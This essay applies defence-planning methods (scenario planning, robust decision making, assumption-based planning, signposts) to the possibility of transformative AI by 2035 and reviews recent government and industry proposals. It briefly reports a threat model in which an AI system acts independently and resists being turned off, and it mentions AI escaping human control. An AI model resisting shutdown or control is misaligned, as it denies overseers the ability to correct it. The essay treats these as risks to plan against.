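The US Navy expects its new Columbia-class missile submarines to serve into the 2080s. The US Air Force received its last B-52 bomber in 1962 and plans to fly the type into the 2050s. A government that orders a large warship in 2027 may not receive it until the mid-2030s, and will then want to use it for 30 years or more. In placing the order, the government is guessing what its navy will need in 2035 and 2065, even if nobody writes the guess down. Postponing the order also involves a guess, because the navy would then enter the 2030s with older ships.

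Military careers and laws also last a long time. Almost everyone who will command an army in 2035 is already an officer. The main US law on when the police may read stored email dates from 1986, before most people had used email.

Long-lived equipment can stay useful even when forecasts are wrong if it has room for change. The B-52's designers didn't foresee satellite navigation or modern cruise missiles, but the aircraft was large enough to carry both. Spare space, electrical power and computing capacity are an inexpensive way to prepare for needs that nobody can predict.

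### Scenario planning

The oil company Shell helped popularize scenario planning in business. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explains that forecasts worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but large errors became more common from the early 1970s. According to *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), Wack observed that forecasts tend to fail when companies need them most, just before a major shift makes whole strategies obsolete. A Singularity would be an extreme case of such a shift.

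The British government's guide *The Futures Toolkit* describes a common version of the method:

1. List the forces that could change the policy area.
2. Place each force on a chart according to how important it is and how certain its outcome is.
3. Choose two forces that are important, uncertain and independent of each other. The extremes of each become the sides of a grid with four squares.
4. Describe life in each of the four worlds, including its economy, politics and international relations.
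5. Give the worlds names that don't favour any of them, discuss what they have in common, and write them up.

Planners then test a policy by assigning a group to each world. Each group decides whether the policy would be robust, redundant or in need of changes in its world, and may not alter that world to make the policy work.

A planner for 2035 might ask whether AI can do nearly all research without human help and whether the great powers cooperate. The possible answers combine into four scenarios. Training people to run a power grid by hand would make sense in all four. A treaty that lets inspectors visit each side's data centres would be possible only in the two where the powers cooperate, so it belongs in a contingency plan.

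The method's main weakness is that it depends on choosing the right two forces. If planners leave out the force that ends up mattering most, all four scenarios will be wrong in the same way.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, a US research organization that began by advising the Air Force, developed a method that tests a plan against far more than four futures. It has four steps:

1. Decision makers set out their goals, their options and the things they can't predict.
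2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the plan's successes from its failures.
4. Decision makers weigh the cost of fixing each weakness against the benefit, then adopt a plan or revise it and repeat the process.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Southern California water agency used the method. The agency had written a 25-year plan without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and in nearly 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Costs rose this much only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

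The agency could cut the number of expensive cases to about 30 by keeping the same plan but checking supply and demand every five years and acting if the gap grew too large. It also chose to expand recycling and storage, which brought the number down to 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking regularly and acting when needed, without a better climate forecast.

In another case, a cost estimate depended on one hidden assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would not compensate uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that under almost any other assumption about compensation, the guarantee would save taxpayers money.

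Robust decision making requires a model that links actions to consequences. Water engineers have such models, but nobody has a reliable model of how superintelligence would affect a war. Running a bad model thousands of times would only make guesses look precise. Planners can still use the method's central idea without a computer by asking what would have to be true for their plan to fail.

### Assumption-based planning and signposts

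RAND also developed a simpler method around that question, for the US Army. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, argue that planning for the single most likely future was reasonable during the Cold War but is risky when no one future is very likely. Their method starts with an existing plan:

1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a major change of plan.
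2. Decide which of them could fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, events that clearly show that an assumption is weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold or, if its failure would be welcome, less likely.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the difference between shaping and hedging actions with the example of someone who needs an unreliable car for a dinner date. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

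The most dangerous assumptions are often the ones nobody has written down. In 1987 Dewar's team noticed that a proposed US military doctrine assumed the country would keep its lead in advanced long-range weapons. The doctrine's writers then revised it to address how to keep that lead. In late 2000 the team found that a manufacturing company was assuming the economic boom would never end. The market fell before the company had finished thinking about a downturn.

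Applied to network security in 2035, the method might produce a table like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's encryption remains safe | Researchers publish a practical attack | Pay experts to look for flaws first | Design systems that can switch methods quickly |
| Large attacks require a skilled team | Police catch individuals who did a team's work | Restrict access to the most dangerous AI tools | Keep backups that no network can reach |
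| Staff can take over if computers fail | A practice shutdown goes badly | Train staff more often | Keep retired operators on call |

A signpost works best if planners attach a date to it, name an official to watch for it and agree on the response beforehand. Otherwise, people who dislike the news can argue that the signpost doesn't count. Dewar and colleagues also warn that an opponent may try to fake a signpost. This is a serious problem with AI because companies have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do and states have reasons to hide it.

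There is little hard evidence that any of these methods leads to better decisions. Dewar acknowledges that nobody can directly count the surprises that a plan prevented. The case for these methods rests mostly on examples from the people who developed them.

### A worked example

A government can plan as usual, bet on the kind of transformation the Singularity thesis predicts, or hedge by preparing partly for both outcomes. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss among the three plans in that future. The following losses are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

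| Plan | Loss if transformation comes | Loss if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning as usual | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Betting on transformation | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Hedging | 40 | 8 | 20 |

If p is the probability of transformation, the expected losses are:

- Planning as usual: 100p
- Betting: 20p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 10p
- Hedging: 40p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 32p

Hedging beats planning as usual when p is above 8/68, or about 12%, and beats betting when p is below 22/42, or about 52%. One official who puts the probability at 15% and another who puts it at 50% should therefore both hedge. They can debate what the hedge should contain without agreeing on the forecast.

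Hedging also has the lowest maximum regret, at 20, compared with 30 for betting and 80 for planning as usual. This comparison doesn't require a probability, which is useful when nobody trusts the available estimates. The drawback is that it favours hedging even when people have good reason to think the probability is tiny. At 2%, for example, hedging has an expected loss of about 8.6, compared with 2 for planning as usual.

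The result depends on a cheap hedge. If it costs more, the government pays the extra amount in both futures.

| Hedge's loss without transformation | Hedge's loss with it | Range in which hedging has the lowest expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 12% to 52% | 20 |
| 16 | 48 | 24% to 33% | 28 |
| 20 | 52 | None | 32 |

When the hedge costs 20, the government should plan as usual if p is below about 27% and bet on transformation if p is higher. At that cost, betting on transformation also has the smallest maximum regret. Officials who present a hedge as the safe middle course should therefore have to show what it costs.

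A good signpost can change which plan is best. For example, a planner who tests a 30% estimate against productivity growth in the early 2030s would raise it to about 77% if growth is fast or lower it to about 9% if growth is slow. Hedging is the best plan today, but betting would be best after fast growth and planning as usual after slow growth. The planner can hedge now and switch later, as long as switching in 2033 isn't much more expensive. It would be much more expensive for a submarine, but might not be for a training programme.

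### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

Suppose planning as usual would lose 1 million in a transformation instead of 100. Hedging then has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of a transformation is above 0.0008%, or one in 125,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of a Singularity that precisely, so anyone who imagines a big enough disaster can seem to justify almost any expense or loss of freedom. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after an unarmed thief who promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over his wallet.

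*The AI guys meet national security* makes a political version of this objection to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence soon after AI matches people at everything, and argued that the United States had to get there before China. The critic objects that Americans would have to sacrifice climate policy, democratic limits and other goals on the promise that superintelligence would later fix everything.

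One answer is to consider the imaginable harm on both sides. Near-total surveillance of the kind Jensen proposed might stop a catastrophic attack, but it might also give a future dictator permanent control. Since both possible losses are enormous, their size no longer favours surveillance, so the planner has to return to evidence about how likely each one is.

The size of a disaster also matters less than how much of it a measure would prevent. Hedging in the original example costs 8 and avoids a loss of 60, so it is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 8/(8 + 60), or about 12%. A measure that costs 8 and avoids no loss isn't worthwhile at any probability, even if the disaster would be total.

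The objection is strong against drastic or hard-to-reverse measures, but it doesn't rule out hedging in general. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project's short-timeline forecasts are much too confident could still put the chance of a transformation by 2035 well above one in 125,000.

### Measures that pay off either way

The easiest hedges to defend are useful even if no transformation comes.

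| Measure | Ordinary danger it reduces | Worth paying for without a Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup systems | Faulty updates, extortion by hackers | Yes |
| Manual skills | Power cuts, loss of satellite signals | Yes |
| Secure software | Everyday hacking | Yes |
| Replacement cryptography | Quantum computers, newly found flaws | Yes |
| Government testing of advanced AI | Crime and accidents involving AI | Probably |
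| Plans to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project | None | No |
| Brain implants that let officers keep pace with machines | None | No |

Armed forces have already revived some manual skills. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching students to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy could jam or attack navigation satellites. This training is cheap, but it takes time away from other subjects, so planners have to choose the few skills that matter most in an outage.

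Developers can make software much more secure without any new science. Many serious flaws come from mistakes in how a program uses memory, and some programming languages prevent most of these mistakes. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of the security flaws in its Android phone software in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as it wrote more new code in these languages.

Replacing old cryptography is urgent because an attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them years later. Information that must stay secret until 2045 needs strong protection now. In 2024 the US standards agency published its first three standards designed to resist quantum computers, and proposed disallowing the older methods after 2035. New methods can fail too. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a later standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Being able to replace a method quickly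 may therefore matter more than which method is chosen.

These measures have limits. Backups would restore a hospital's records after an attack, but they wouldn't help much against a rival state with far better weapons or against an AI system that people could no longer control. A planner who takes those dangers seriously has to consider some measures from the bottom of the table and should expect to defend them with a forecast.

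### What analysts now propose

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about a paper he had written with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. He asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million of the best programmers. The paper's five problems are:

- **Wonder weapons:** a sudden breakthrough might give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyber attack that leaves its enemy unable to respond in kind.
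- **Systemic shifts:** widespread use of AI might change the balance of power, for example by making it easier to find forces than to hide them.
- **Empowered nonexperts:** AI might guide amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities:** an AI system might act independently and resist attempts to turn it off.
- **Instability:** countries racing to build advanced AI might start a war out of fear or misjudgement.

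Mitre calls advanced AI plausible and gives no date, so his list works as a set of scenarios. He suggests using it to check whether the US defence strategy has gaps. In a video of the testimony, he also recommends that the government learn what the technology can do, let military staff experiment with it and plan for emergencies. Most of this advice would be sensible even if AI progress stopped. However, the list doesn't resolve conflicts between the problems, such as when a country makes instability worse by hurrying to build a wonder weapon before its rivals do.

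RAND has tested how officials might handle such a conflict. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise about two rival projects. Participants first learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a US company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who worried most about safety would give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Both responses depended on whether the claims from companies and spies were true, so participants wanted the government to be able to check them quickly. That ability is a good hedge because it is useful whether the claims are true or false.

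Other work has concentrated on futures in which very advanced AI arrives. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a US Army officer's master's thesis, describes four futures for 2040, including a cold war between equal superintelligences and an open conflict in which they take part. Superintelligence arrives in all four, so testing a plan only against them would not show how it performs in a world without superintelligence. Participants in the workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* concluded that governments should prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

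*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyber attacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. The three predicted that fear of sabotage would discourage any state from trying. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

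Critics, including analysts at RAND, reply that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A nuclear state can wait for an enemy to attack before it retaliates, but a state that wants to prevent superintelligence has to strike first, on uncertain evidence. Nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, and a government could hide or spread out its computers. An attack on data centres could also start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. The proposal therefore makes sense only to someone who expects superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming power, and even then these risks remain.

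Researchers also disagree about when the danger would be greatest. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the main risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself. If they come from the uncertain period, planners can't wait for a clear announcement before preparing.

### What governments and companies are doing

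The US defence authorization law for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study where AI more advanced than today's is heading, including AGI, and propose how the armed forces should adopt and control it. Its report is due by the end of January 2027. The committee is a modest hedge because it costs little and Congress can close it if the forecasts prove wrong.

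In October 2026, President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a week after he met the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Unlike outside analysts, an intelligence chief can bring secret information about foreign projects. The force will be most useful if it also employs people who can test the companies' claims.

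The Air Force is again studying 2035 at the base where Jensen wrote his paper. The LeMay Center's *Air Force Doctrine 2035* is an 11-month project to work out how new technology should change the way the service fights. It covers AI, robotics, biotechnology, quantum science and advanced materials, a list close to Jensen's four fields. The project starts from an "accelerated pace of technological change", but it doesn't rely on a Singularity, and its stated aim is to avoid surprise. The center scheduled an unclassified wargame for 21 April 2026 with military staff, technologists and strategists. A wargame is a good way to find weak assumptions if some players face a world where the new technology arrives late or doesn't work.

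Companies have made their own proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law covering the developers of the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

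David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The criticism is somewhat persuasive for the testing rules, since a new company would have less income to pay for the same tests. It is less persuasive for the waiting period, which would hold back the leading companies most because they have the strongest models to deploy.

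Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A delay by one company alone does little, which is an argument for a law or an international agreement rather than voluntary restraint.

### Six signposts before 2035

A planner could adopt the following signposts now. The thresholds are judgements, and a different planner might reasonably set them higher or lower.

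| By the end of | Event | Response if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI completes half of a set of tasks that take skilled people 1,000 hours each | Review long-term plans every few months instead of every few years |
| 2029 | Independent evaluators confirm that AI does a leading company's research with no human contribution | Start paying for some measures that are useful only in a transformation |
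| 2030 | Someone breaks a widely used encryption method in practice | Switch methods immediately |
| 2031 | One person using AI shuts down an essential service across a large country for a week | Move money from monitoring to backups and manual operation |
| 2032 | Robots build and equip a large factory with a tenth of the usual human labour | Assume that rivals can expand weapons production much faster |
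| 2034 | Wages' share of US national income falls five percentage points below its 2026 level | Reform taxes and protect institutions that rely on people's bargaining power |

The deadline for the 1,000-hour signpost is about six months later than METR's current trend implies. If AI still falls well short by then, planners should give less weight to the shortest forecasts. The absence of a national shutdown would be much weaker evidence, because very few people want to cause one.

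Planners should start replacing old methods before the encryption signpost appears, because replacement can take decades, as it has with SHA-1. If someone breaks a major method before the replacement is complete, the agencies responsible should abandon the planned timetable and disconnect their most sensitive systems until they have replaced the broken method.
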